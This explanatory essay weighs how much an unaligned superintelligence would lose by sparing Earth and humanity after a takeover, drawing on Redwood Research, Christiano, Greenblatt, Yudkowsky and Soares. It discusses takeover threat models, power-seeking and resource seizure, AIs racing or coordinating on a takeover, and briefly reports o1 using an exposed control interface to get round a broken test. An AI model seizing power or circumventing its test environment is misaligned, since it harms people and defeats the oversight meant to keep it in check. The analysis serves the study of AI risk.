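# What it would cost an expanding superintelligence to leave Earth and humanity intact

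## What it would mean to spare Earth, and how the cost is counted

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. An unaligned AI has goals its makers did not intend, and those goals may not include human survival. Researchers who worry about an unaligned superintelligence disagree about what would happen to people after it took control. Some expect it to consume Earth for energy and raw material. Others answer that Earth is a tiny fraction of what such an AI could reach, so even a very weak reason to leave people alone might be enough. Much of the dispute depends on how much the AI would give up by letting humanity live.

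### The situation after a takeover

The question of cost arises once an AI has taken over. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation, with no human group controlling them. The definition excludes AIs that gained this power through bargains with humans which they largely kept. The question of cost also leaves aside deaths during the struggle and AIs that actively want people dead. It concerns the outcome the essay expects by default from an AI with no motive to keep people alive, in which its industry grows until it boils the oceans or takes the planet apart, and people die as a by-product.

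The usual reason for expecting growth on that scale is that energy and matter help with almost any goal. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, needs metal and power. One that wants to prove theorems needs computers and electricity. Even an AI that wants only to survive can use more material for spare copies and defences. Bostrom calls acquiring resources a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for a wide range of final goals.

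Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the idea that artificial agents would tend to seek power. He represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events, gives the agent a randomly drawn ranking of the possible outcomes, and asks whether most such rankings favour the branches that bring more power. He finds some truth in the claim, but also that many options can't be clearly ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and an AI that has just taken over the world is in that position.

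An agent that would benefit from more resources won't necessarily seek them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many arguments get from one to the other by assuming that an AI has definite goals and optimises for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a reason to expect an AI to seek resources anyway in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He argues that training probably leaves an AI with a jumble of goals, and that if even one of them extends over the whole world, the AI does a little better with every extra unit of energy. That is plausible but hardly proven. An AI that didn't seek resources would have little to lose by leaving Earth alone, though it might still kill people through carelessness. Redwood Research adds that if several AIs share power, a fast expansion needs only some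 of them to want one, unless the others agree to prevent it or fight it.

### From one star to the reachable universe

Almost all of the Sun's light misses the planets and escapes into space. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilisation would catch its star's light by surrounding the star with collectors. He had in mind a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits" (quoted in *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres*, 2008), now usually called a Dyson swarm. A solid shell would tend to drift, possibly into the Sun (*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, 2021). Separate collectors can start work one at a time, and power from the early ones goes into making more. Because of this feedback, *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) expects that a builder who mined Mercury could finish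 a swarm in decades. That paper's swarm orbits at ten times the Sun's radius, far inside Earth's orbit. A complete swarm at that distance would turn Earth's daylight into infrared heat or cut it off altogether.

The reachable universe extends past the Solar System to everything that a probe leaving now at close to the speed of light could ever reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls it the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. It has an edge because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so the most distant galaxies recede too quickly for anything to catch them.

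Spreading from one star to the entire reachable universe may take surprisingly little energy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a design in which fixed launchers send out probes, each carrying a self-copying machine of about 30 grams that builds whatever it needs from local material when it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about six hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to start the settlement. An AI that had only the sunlight falling on Earth would need roughly a million and a half years to collect the same energy. This is why most accounts of an AI's expansion have it build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, or at least a good part of one, early on.

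### Three forms of sparing

"Leaving humanity alive" covers at least three different outcomes, and they carry different prices.

The most demanding way to spare Earth is to leave it intact. The AI leaves the planet, its sunlight and its biosphere as they are, and builds elsewhere. If it surrounds the Sun, it must leave a gap for Earth's sunlight or supply equivalent light by other means.

The AI could give up less by keeping people alive in shelters, built on Earth or in space, while it uses up the rest of the planet. As a rough guide to the energy this could take, Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts. That is less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food, cleaning air and keeping the shelters fit to live in would take more energy, but the total could be many times larger and still be a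 small share of that sunlight.

Brain scans, or uploads, take the fewest resources of all the options. The AI records each person's mind in enough detail to run it as software, then runs or stores it. Armstrong and Sandberg consider 100 terabytes a reasonable estimate for the connections in one brain, and they calculate that a diamond using two types of carbon atom as bits could hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. At that density, the scans of eight billion people would fit into about 130 grams. Nobody can build such a store today, and a less perfect one would be bulkier, but it would still need only a trivial amount of material.

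Redwood Research counts a scan without consent as death if the person would still object to it on reflection, but not if the person agreed or would be content with the result. Many people would apply a stricter standard for survival. The standard affects the cost estimate because a low cost for scans does not show that keeping people physically alive on a living planet would also cost little. An AI that cared only slightly about human survival, or was selling it to someone else, might well look for the least costly version that satisfied itself or the buyer.

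### A share of what?

The share of resources a superintelligence would give up by sparing Earth depends on the total it is compared with. Earth contains a modest but noticeable share of the matter in the Solar System's planets, receives a minute share of the Sun's light, and is a negligible part of the reachable universe.

| The total | What humanity would keep | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
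| Light from the Sun | The sunlight that falls on Earth | About 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ (1 part in 2.2 billion) |
| Mass of the Sun's eight planets | The whole of Earth | About 0.2% (1 part in 450) |
| Stars in the reachable universe | The whole of the Sun | 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻²³ |

Earth's share of the AI's resources differs greatly from row to row. In the AI's first years of growth, Earth is almost everything it owns. Once it can mine the other planets, Earth falls to a fraction of a percent, although it still makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, which are easier to take apart than the gas giants. By the time its probes have reached other galaxies, the entire Solar System is a negligible share. People who disagree about whether Earth is valuable or worthless to the AI are sometimes using different rows.

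The loss can also be stated in two ways. The fractional cost is the share the AI gives up of everything it could ever obtain, and the absolute cost is the same loss counted in stars or galaxies. If an AI postponed its departure from the Solar System by one year to protect Earth, Ord's figures put the fractional cost at about one part in five billion and the absolute cost at about three galaxies. Ord, who was writing about human expansion, thinks the fractional cost is what matters for most purposes. If a year's wait made the spacecraft faster by even one part in five billion, the gain would offset the loss.

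That reasoning compares one use of the universe with a slightly better version of the same use, so it does not settle how an AI would weigh galaxies against people. Suppose that sparing humanity requires giving up an amount of resources *C*, that the AI could obtain *R* in all, and that it would give up at most *w* for human survival. It spares people if *w* is greater than *C*. If the AI would give up a fixed share *f* of whatever it could obtain, then *w* = *fR*, and it spares people if *f* is greater than *C*/*R*, the fraction of its resources it would lose. A share of one billionth would then cover the year's delay. But *w* may be a fixed amount that does not grow with *R*. An AI might, for example, value the survival of humanity only as much as one extra star. If it also has linear returns, meaning that each further star is worth as much to it as the last, it will take the three galaxies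 instead of sparing humanity. A "small" motive to spare humanity could therefore mean one that is small as a share of the AI's resources or one that is small compared with a single star.

### The four items on the bill

The AI's losses come under four headings: sunlight, matter, delay and security.

Sunlight is the simplest loss to measure. The AI cannot use the light that reaches Earth for its own projects, and this loss continues for as long as the Sun shines, but it is very small. The launches Armstrong and Sandberg describe require six hours of the Sun's output. Collecting that energy would take about ten millionths of a second longer if the AI left Earth its light.

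An AI that spares Earth gives up the planet's matter and the chemical energy in its living things. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI could both burn the biosphere and harvest the Sun, and would burn the biosphere as long as it yielded more energy than it took to gather. That is a fair point about indifference, but the energy gained would be small. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* gives the biosphere's mass as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ kilograms, about a billionth of Earth's.

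Sparing Earth can also delay the AI's expansion. The AI's first factories will probably stand on Earth, among people, and the fastest way to multiply them would ruin the human habitat. To avoid that, the AI has to grow more slowly, move its industry into space sooner than it otherwise would, or pause while it gets people to safety. During the delay, distant galaxies pass out of reach. Redwood Research thinks this is probably the largest source of lost resources. By Ord's figures, the expansion of space puts thousands of stars out of reach every second, so the AI would lose more by starting one second late than by permanently giving humanity the entire Sun after finishing its launches.

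The last item is security. Soares points out that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. The AI must either watch people closely enough to prevent this or accept some risk. Watching them takes energy and material, which one can count like any other resource. The risk is harder to measure because the AI could lose the whole reachable universe. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of that is an expected loss of a billionth of the reachable universe, which can outweigh all the other energy and material the AI would give up by sparing Earth.

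Leaving Earth intact incurs all four costs. Shelters free nearly all the sunlight and matter, but the AI still has to build them, collect people and keep watch. Stored scans need no guards, since a stored mind cannot build anything, but the AI must take time to scan people before its expansion kills them. If delay is the main cost, shelters and scans could be much closer in total cost than the 800 gigawatts for shelters and 130 grams of diamond for scans suggest.

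### Why the total matters

If sparing Earth costs an AI little enough, even a faint concern for people left over from training could be enough to make it do so. Redwood Research makes this argument about deaths from industrial expansion, but warns that faint concern would do little to stop an AI that found killing useful for taking power, or one that wanted people dead. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would help even in the case of expansion. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI's other preferences would probably distort its concern for people, so that even at a low cost it would preserve some altered version of humanity more to its taste.

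The AI could also be paid to spare humanity. Aliens might one day offer it something for live humans or their scans. A stranger proposal, simulation-based trade, has circulated since at least 2007, and David Matolcsi gives a concrete version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. In his version, a civilisation like ours succeeds in building an AI that shares its goals, and comes to own a large part of its universe. It spends a little of that wealth on simulated worlds in which an unaligned AI takes over, and makes them so convincing that a young AI cannot tell them from reality. If the AI inside a simulation spares its humans, the civilisation reveals itself and hands over ten real planets. If the AI harms them, it gets, at best, a server to run on. An unaligned AI that has just taken over a real world therefore can't be sure that it isn't in a simulation.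 Sparing Earth loses it one planet if the world is real and earns it ten if the world is a test, so an AI that values every planet equally should spare Earth whenever it puts the chance of such a test above one in eleven. But if sparing humanity meant waiting a year, the AI would lose three galaxies, which ten planets do not come close to repaying. It would then need either a far larger offer or a reason to care about the fraction of its resources it loses rather than the absolute amount.

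## The view that sparing humanity costs almost nothing

The lowest estimates of what a superintelligence would lose by sparing humanity come from Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the widely used method of training AI models on human feedback. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research and wrote its essay on fatalities from AI takeover. Both think a takeover could kill billions of people, but they dispute that the AI's pursuit of resources makes those deaths nearly certain. They argue that an AI that has already won would lose very little by letting people live.

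### A billionth to a trillionth

In a 2023 reply to Soares's argument about what an indifferent AI would do, Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans.

Delay accounts for nearly all of that figure, because an AI that keeps Earth livable cannot build factories and power plants as fast as it otherwise would. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than to a year, though he found it hard to estimate because it depends on how the AI's rapid growth unfolds. He thought it would be more like hours or days on the view he associates with MIRI, in which an AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very quickly. He considers that view implausible, but anyone who holds it has reason to lower the figure further.

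As a rough check, if a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, as Ord's figures suggest, a month loses one part in 60 billion and a day about one part in two trillion. Christiano's range therefore corresponds to delays of about two days to five years. His guess of a month is well within that range, and the loss would stay below a billionth even if the true delay were 50 times longer.

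He thought the other gains from killing people mattered far less than speed. Burning the biosphere for energy would let the AI grow slightly faster, which he called a rounding error. He said the same of the added security, since a very powerful AI could keep humanity harmless with much less than a trillionth of its resources. He also thought the by-products of rapid industry were a more important and more believable threat to people than a Dyson swarm. This fits his emphasis on delay, because a finished swarm can let sunlight through to Earth with almost no loss, while the AI would have to restrain its early industry when growth matters most.

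### A price for each form of sparing

Greenblatt's 2025 essay distinguishes between an intact Earth, shelters and brain scans. The right-hand column of the table translates his estimates using Ord's figures.

| Form of sparing | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Intact Earth | Probably less than a billionth of the AI's resources | A delay of less than five years |
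| Shelters | Less than an intact Earth: probably under a month's delay, very likely under a year's | Probably less than one part in 60 billion |
| Brain scans | About a trillionth, possibly less | A delay of about two days |

In discussion of the essay, Greenblatt estimated that leaving Earth intact and growing more in space would delay the AI's expansion by less than three years, and probably less than one. Even a three-year delay would keep the loss under a billionth. In the shelter scenario, he imagines the AI expanding at full speed until it has enough industry to build the shelters, pausing if necessary while it collects people, and then finishing the expansion.

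The figure for brain scans is harder to defend, because scanning people takes time, as does collecting them for shelters. When a reader questioned the gap between the two figures, Greenblatt called the delays comparable. A figure of one trillionth allows less than two days of delay for scanning everyone on Earth. The AI could stay within that limit if it scanned people while expanding and this barely slowed the expansion, but then it might be able to build and fill shelters in the same way.

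All these numbers are guesses. Greenblatt describes his essay as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and neither he nor Christiano derived the figures from a model of how an AI's industry would grow. The ranking of the options is more reliable than the figures, because an AI that can spare the resources to leave Earth intact can also choose an option that requires fewer.

### Why a whole star adds so little

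If people survive the expansion, what they receive afterwards adds very little to the AI's total loss. Greenblatt argues that the AI could give humanity an entire star a few decades later, and that this loss would be negligible compared with the initial delay. While the AI is still building its launchers, the Sun is by far its largest source of power, and any delay to the work there delays every later launch. Once the probes have left, the AI no longer depends on the Sun. By Ord's figures, a month's delay loses the AI more than ten billion stars, so giving up one more increases the loss by less than one part in ten billion.

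The kind of survival an AI might offer depends on whether the main burden of sparing people is upkeep or delay. If it were upkeep, even an AI with some concern for people would be tempted to keep them in the smallest possible shelters, or to store their scans without running them. If it is delay, giving people comfortable lives rather than bare ones adds almost nothing to the burden. Greenblatt therefore expects that an AI that had scanned people's minds would run them if it had any motive to.

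The argument assumes that the AI values distant resources as much as nearby ones. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, and so could not use the rest of the universe instead.

### A hundred dollars a year

Even if sparing humanity takes few resources, an AI will do it only if it has some motive that outweighs the loss. To show how weak that motive could be, Christiano compares the loss with what human societies would spend on things they barely care about. The world's income is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is $100 and a billionth is $100,000. He thinks most societies would willingly spend much more than a trillionth of their income on any of a long list of aims. His examples include preserving the environment, avoiding the deaths of people they mostly don't care about, helping aliens, treating fictional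 characters well and respecting gods whose existence they doubt.

In a related exchange with Soares, he applied the comparison to kindness, meaning caring about what weaker creatures want. He thinks humanity uses much more than a millionth of its resources to protect the preferences of weak creatures, with only a small part of that going to cows. On the same scale, a millionth is $100 million a year.

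The comparison may fail because, among eight billion people with different tastes, somebody will spend $100 on almost anything, while a single AI might have no such variety. Christiano answers that one mind can contain many unrelated wants. Each person's preferences are a jumble, and he expects an AI's to be messy too. The more separate preferences it has, the better the chance that at least a trillionth of their total weight favours treating weaker creatures well. He also doubts that training would remove such a weak motive, because it would almost never get in the way. Developers train AI models to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the models for appearing kind themselves.

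Humans are the only example of a mind this intelligent, and one example is weak evidence about AIs. Christiano argues that the case for expecting no kindness at all is weaker still, because nobody has a well-grounded account of which minds turn out kind. This seems like a good argument against near-certainty that the AI would let everyone die, but it doesn't show that kindness is likely. Christiano said he could see the chance of an AI caring a little falling to 50%, though not to 10%.

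When asked how much trade and the AI's own kindness each contributed to his view, Greenblatt tentatively answered 60% trade and 40% kindness. By trade he means compensation from aliens or through arrangements like the simulation proposal. In the essay he gives about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive, from whatever source, to keep people alive. If it does, he gives about a 20% chance that the motive would fail to protect them from industrial expansion. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough.

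Greenblatt uses "small motive" to mean a willingness to give up a fixed share of the AI's resources, something like a billionth or a trillionth, rather than a fixed amount. He thinks such a motive is fairly natural. People care about how they treat others as well as how much they end up with, and he observes that even relatively utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to leave any of it to humans.

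### When the cost stops being small

Both men's estimates apply to an AI that is patient, firmly in power and free of serious rivals.

An impatient AI loses more by waiting. Greenblatt says his argument fails if a month's delay would make the AI lose much more than a millionth of everything it values. An AI with an annual discount rate of 1% values a gain 1% less for each year it has to wait. Postponing everything by a month would lose it about 0.08% of the total, about 800 times Greenblatt's threshold. But he adds that most kinds of impatience would make a takeover less likely. Much of what an impatient AI wanted might have lost its value by the time it had won, so it would have more reason to accept a deal with humans.

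Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. As a group, the AIs lose almost nothing from a short delay, but one of them can lose a great deal to another. Suppose two equally large AIs each double their industry every month. If one stops growing for a month to protect people, it ends up half the size of its rival, and its share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third. An AI without rivals would lose one part in 60 billion from the same delay. Greenblatt makes the same exception for an industrial race, if the competitors can't agree to slow down and any one of them would lose a substantial share by protecting people.

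An AI that is still fighting humans for control may be too weak to contain people without killing them, or it may carry out threats to force governments to back down. Christiano sees this as basically the same problem as a war between AIs, because a little extra speed or safety can decide who wins.

Greenblatt's argument also requires the AI to act on its motive. People and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing minor priorities that would take few resources but are unrelated to their other work, because organising the effort is more trouble than the aim is worth to them. This weakens the $100 comparison somewhat, since humanity would pay $100 for many things that nobody ever arranges. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better able to handle such details, and he considers neglect plausible but unlikely.

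These conditions can fail, and the takeover itself could be deadly. Greenblatt therefore expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%.

### What the two said in 2026

The cost estimates date from 2023 and 2025. In 2026 Christiano and Greenblatt also estimated how likely a takeover is. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that Christiano, lecturing in Toronto that November, called a takeover within three years something like a coin flip if AI development continued as fast as possible. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if they could not maintain a habitable environment, a danger he had also described in 2023. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the following year was nearer to 10% than to 1%. In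 the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by 2040 at around 35 to 40%.

Some of what they said bears on whether the conditions for a low cost would hold. Christiano told Patel that very powerful AI systems, or the techniques for building them, could well leak or be stolen while their developers held them back for safety. That would make a contest between several AIs more likely. Greenblatt described a scenario in which AIs from different companies instead join the same takeover, partly because they have a shared lineage and may share stored memories. AIs that can coordinate on a takeover might also be able to agree not to race afterwards. But the AIs in his scenario crave high scores on their assigned tasks, and if they want those scores soon, a month's delay could cost them far more than one part in 60 billion.

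## The view that an indifferent AI refuses even a tiny cost

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept every number in Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates and still expect an unaligned superintelligence to let humanity die. Their argument concerns an AI that places no value on human survival. Such an AI would gain nothing by sparing people, so it would have no reason to accept even a very small loss to do so.

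### Bernard Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky wrote his essay on the Sun, which MIRI republished, to answer a claim common among effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. They argued that the Solar System is so large that superintelligences will have no use for Earth. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky applies that fraction to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, and gets $77.18. Arnault could give a stranger that sum without noticing, but being rich doesn't make him do it.

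Yudkowsky argues only that a powerful agent won't give up even a small part of its wealth for something that doesn't interest it. Arnault may well give to causes he cares about, and he could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one. Random generosity wouldn't help either, because Arnault would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he might spend $77 on.

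The most an indifferent AI would give up for human survival, *w*, is zero. It would therefore not spare humanity if doing so meant giving up even a trillionth of a planet.

The analogy is imperfect because the stranger asks Arnault for a gift, while humanity would be asking to keep sunlight it already has. Many people who wouldn't give a stranger $77 also wouldn't steal $77 from him. But this difference wouldn't matter to an indifferent AI, because it has no respect for people's lives or property.

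The size of the Solar System matters more than Yudkowsky allows if an AI cares only faintly about people. He also thinks that size hardly matters for an AI that does care, because it could power people's bodies with a sliver of Earth's own sunlight. An AI with only Earth's sunlight would have to devote about five millionths of its energy to those bodies. An AI with the Sun's whole output could leave Earth all its light by giving up a share ten thousand times smaller. A larger Solar System can't give an AI a motive to keep people alive, but if the AI would give up some fixed share of whatever it has, the share that people need is much smaller.

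### Taking both

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares addresses the common question of why an AI would bother with Earth when it could mine asteroids or collect sunlight elsewhere. He argues that the AI can use Earth as well, because it can build more machines to exploit every source worth the effort, including both the biosphere and the Sun.

Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. His figure is the right order of magnitude. If Earth's living things have a mass of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ kilograms and burn about as well as dry wood, burning them all would release as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in one day to two weeks. The Sun emits that much energy in all directions in less than a thousandth of a second.

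Christiano is right to call the gain from not sparing Earth a rounding error, but an indifferent AI has no reason to give up even that. Soares suggests that the extra energy could speed up the AI's thinking or its probes, letting it get to a few more galaxies before they recede out of reach.

An estimate of the effort of gathering resources should count what else the same machines could be doing. Early on, when machines are scarce, building power plants might be more useful than burning forests, so the AI would leave the forests for later, but this would only delay their loss. Soares notes that the AI can kill people without wanting anything from their bodies, because the biosphere freezes once collectors around the Sun capture its light.

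### Why trade would not pay for the sunlight

Humanity might try to buy its sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to get $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if the cookie is worth more than $77 to him, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

Hopes for trade with AI often rest on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. The economist David Ricardo set it out in 1817. In Yudkowsky's example, two imaginary countries each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

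| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hotdogs in 9 hours, while Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, which leaves each country with 30 of both. Yudkowsky's arithmetic is correct. A hotdog takes Freedonia as long to make as 2.25 buns but takes Sylvania only as long as 1.5, so both countries save time when they trade at two buns per hotdog.

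The calculation compares trading with being left alone. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem assumes both sides have the option of being left alone, and doesn't rule out that one could do better still by killing the other and taking its property. Freedonia saves one hour by trading. If seizing Sylvania's fields would save it two hours, after accounting for the effort of conquest, a Freedonia that cared nothing for Sylvanians would take the fields.

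The more productive an AI is compared with people, the more attractive it becomes to seize their resources instead of trading with them. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI takes the person's 10,000 joules, it can make 500 videos. Even if the person gave videos away, the AI would save only 20 joules on each. Taking the energy is therefore better for the AI unless the seizure uses up nearly all of it.

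The theorem also assumes that both workers stay alive. A horse can have a comparative advantage at pulling carts and still earn less than the price of its hay. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. They say a few of the remaining horses are still useful and people keep the rest because they love them. Yudkowsky's human example is the European conquest of the Americas, in which Europeans traded with Native Americans but also took their land.

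*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people will not lose their work as horses did, because human work is far from a perfect substitute for AI work and the people who own AIs will spend their gains on things humans can make. It concedes that comparative advantage guarantees people work, but not wages high enough to buy food. The argument is even weaker after a takeover, because humans would no longer own the AIs.

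People might remain useful in some other way. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants*, the essay that partly prompted Soares's, observes that humans get no work out of ants mainly because the two can't communicate. AIs and humans can communicate, so humans may not become useless so easily. Soares replies that a capable enough AI could take a person apart and build a better trading partner from the atoms. He says people keep cows partly because nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's raw material into something more useful. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of the supplement, he and Yudkowsky point to chess, where a human-AI team beats a human but loses to an AI playing alone. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design a range of minds more varied than humanity's and run them on less energy.

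That argument is persuasive about labour, but people might have other things to offer. A person's memories, or the history of a species that built a superintelligence, can't be made from scratch. An AI that wanted those would have some reason to preserve them, though a scan might be enough.

### Why some AI would want all the sunlight

All of this matters only if the AI has a use for the light. A superintelligence that needed only a few gigawatts would have no reason to surround the Sun. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting one that would use far more is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped there, Meta or a dozen start-ups would carry on. A single AI that tries to take everything is enough, just as billionaires exist even though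 most people have no interest in becoming one.

He also thinks training for hard problems produces this kind of AI. His example comes from OpenAI's 2024 tests of an early version of its o1 model, which had to break into a program and read a hidden string of text. A bug prevented the program from starting, so o1 scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the string. Yudkowsky attributes this persistence to training that rewarded the model for reaching correct answers, which taught it to notice errors and try other routes. In a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quoted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that ever harder tasks will turn an AI into something that "never gives up". They add in *Can we just train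 AIs to be more passive and docile?* that when AIs have acted lazily, the labs have retrained them to push harder.

A persistent AI does not necessarily have a use for unlimited resources, however. o1 went to great lengths to finish its task, but the task had an end, and a star's worth of extra energy would not have improved the answer. Yudkowsky's other example is the chess engine Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. But DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo often gave up points once it was safely ahead, because it maximised its chance of winning rather than its lead. Yudkowsky and Soares also ask people who say they have no great ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a reliable genie offered. Most would probably say yes, which suggests that people's aims grow with their power, but wiping out malaria would not take the Sun's whole output.

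The argument can survive these objections because it assumes so little about what the AI wants. An AI that cares nothing for people will take Earth's sunlight if the light is worth more to it than the effort of collecting it. Even an AI with a limited goal might use spare energy to check that it had succeeded and to guard the result. An AI whose goal was to make exactly a million paperclips could keep recounting them for as long as it had power. An AI with many goals would have a use for the light if more energy always helped with just one of them. Yudkowsky expects such goals to be common, because a goal that covers the whole world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort.

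An AI might still leave the light alone if it disliked effort, or disliked changing the world more than its task required. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Can we just make it lazy?* that an AI which stops at "good enough" could find it just as easy to build a harder-working AI to do the job, or to remove its own laziness. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* they predict that even a huge international effort to train restraint into an AI would produce only a superficial fix that fails as the AI grows more capable. Their main reason is that, in their reading of past research, "push on reality" keeps turning out to be a simpler and more stable plan than "push a little, and build nothing that pushes harder".

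This is an informed prediction, not a proof. A lazy AI that builds an ambitious servant has to make sure the servant shares its goals, which is the same problem humans failed to solve. A cautious AI might therefore decide that doing its own work is less trouble. *Bounded AI might be viable* argues for systems whose possible effects people can reason about reliably, although it concedes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic aren't interested in building them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some of the unintended preferences AIs acquire will take little to satisfy, and that developers should consider satisfying them. An AI with only such preferences might never seek the resources of a star.

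Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when many companies are building many AIs, because it would be surprising if all of them were easily satisfied. It is weaker as a prediction about any particular AI. The easily satisfied AIs might also restrain one that isn't, if they had the power and a reason to.

### How likely is complete indifference?

Christiano says an AI with no concern for people could kill them for their resources, but he considers this less likely than deaths from conflict or from an AI whose goals clash with human survival. He thinks even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the small gain from killing them, though an AI might instead have a slight preference for people being dead.

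Carl Shulman, a longtime researcher on the risks of advanced AI, agreed with nearly all of Christiano's reply but conceded less. An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them for trade or science, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would respond if it killed them. Then *w* is above zero even if the AI has no kindness. The Arnault argument therefore applies only to an AI with no reason to preserve people, which is a stronger condition than not caring about them.

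Shulman also objected to what the public was being told. Most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with distant galaxies. He argued that telling them they will almost certainly die is misleading if that is not the likely outcome, much as it would be misleading for climate activists to say that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares answered that his essay was only about indifference. He acknowledged that the argument for likely extinction also needs the premise that AIs won't care about people, which he believes but had not tried to establish there. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an altered imitation of humans, which he counts as death.

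*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that a superintelligence won't need people and "won't leave us alone" (quoted in Huntington's 2026 review). The book's supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, makes two central points: humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, though they still consider it overwhelmingly likely that AI would kill everyone.

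Their confidence therefore depends on how likely the second premise is, which the Arnault analogy can't show because it assumes that premise. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares humanity to orangutans, which most people would like to thrive, though people destroy their forests for the land. Mild goodwill can therefore fail to protect a species when its habitat has other uses. But farmland and timber are worth far more than a billionth of humanity's resources, so orangutans need much stronger goodwill from people than people would need from an AI.

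Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect training to leave an AI with a jumble of preferences. Yudkowsky infers that at least one will be unlimited, and Christiano that at least one will favour keeping people alive. Yudkowsky's inference is safer, because almost any unlimited goal would lead the AI to seek more energy, but only a fairly specific preference would lead it to keep existing people alive.

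## The view that the cost is high at the moment it must be paid

On a third view, humanity will one day need only a negligible share of what a superintelligence owns, but people must first survive the AI's early growth, when they still hold much of the land, fuel and machinery that it wants.

### What a small share buys

Suppose an AI reaches a settlement with humanity that gives people 0.01% of all resources. People would starve on that share at the beginning of the AI's expansion, since 0.01% of the world's income today is $10 billion a year, or a little over a dollar per person. The same share would make them rich once the AI has a complete Dyson swarm, because 0.01% of the swarm's power is more than 200,000 times the sunlight that falls on Earth.

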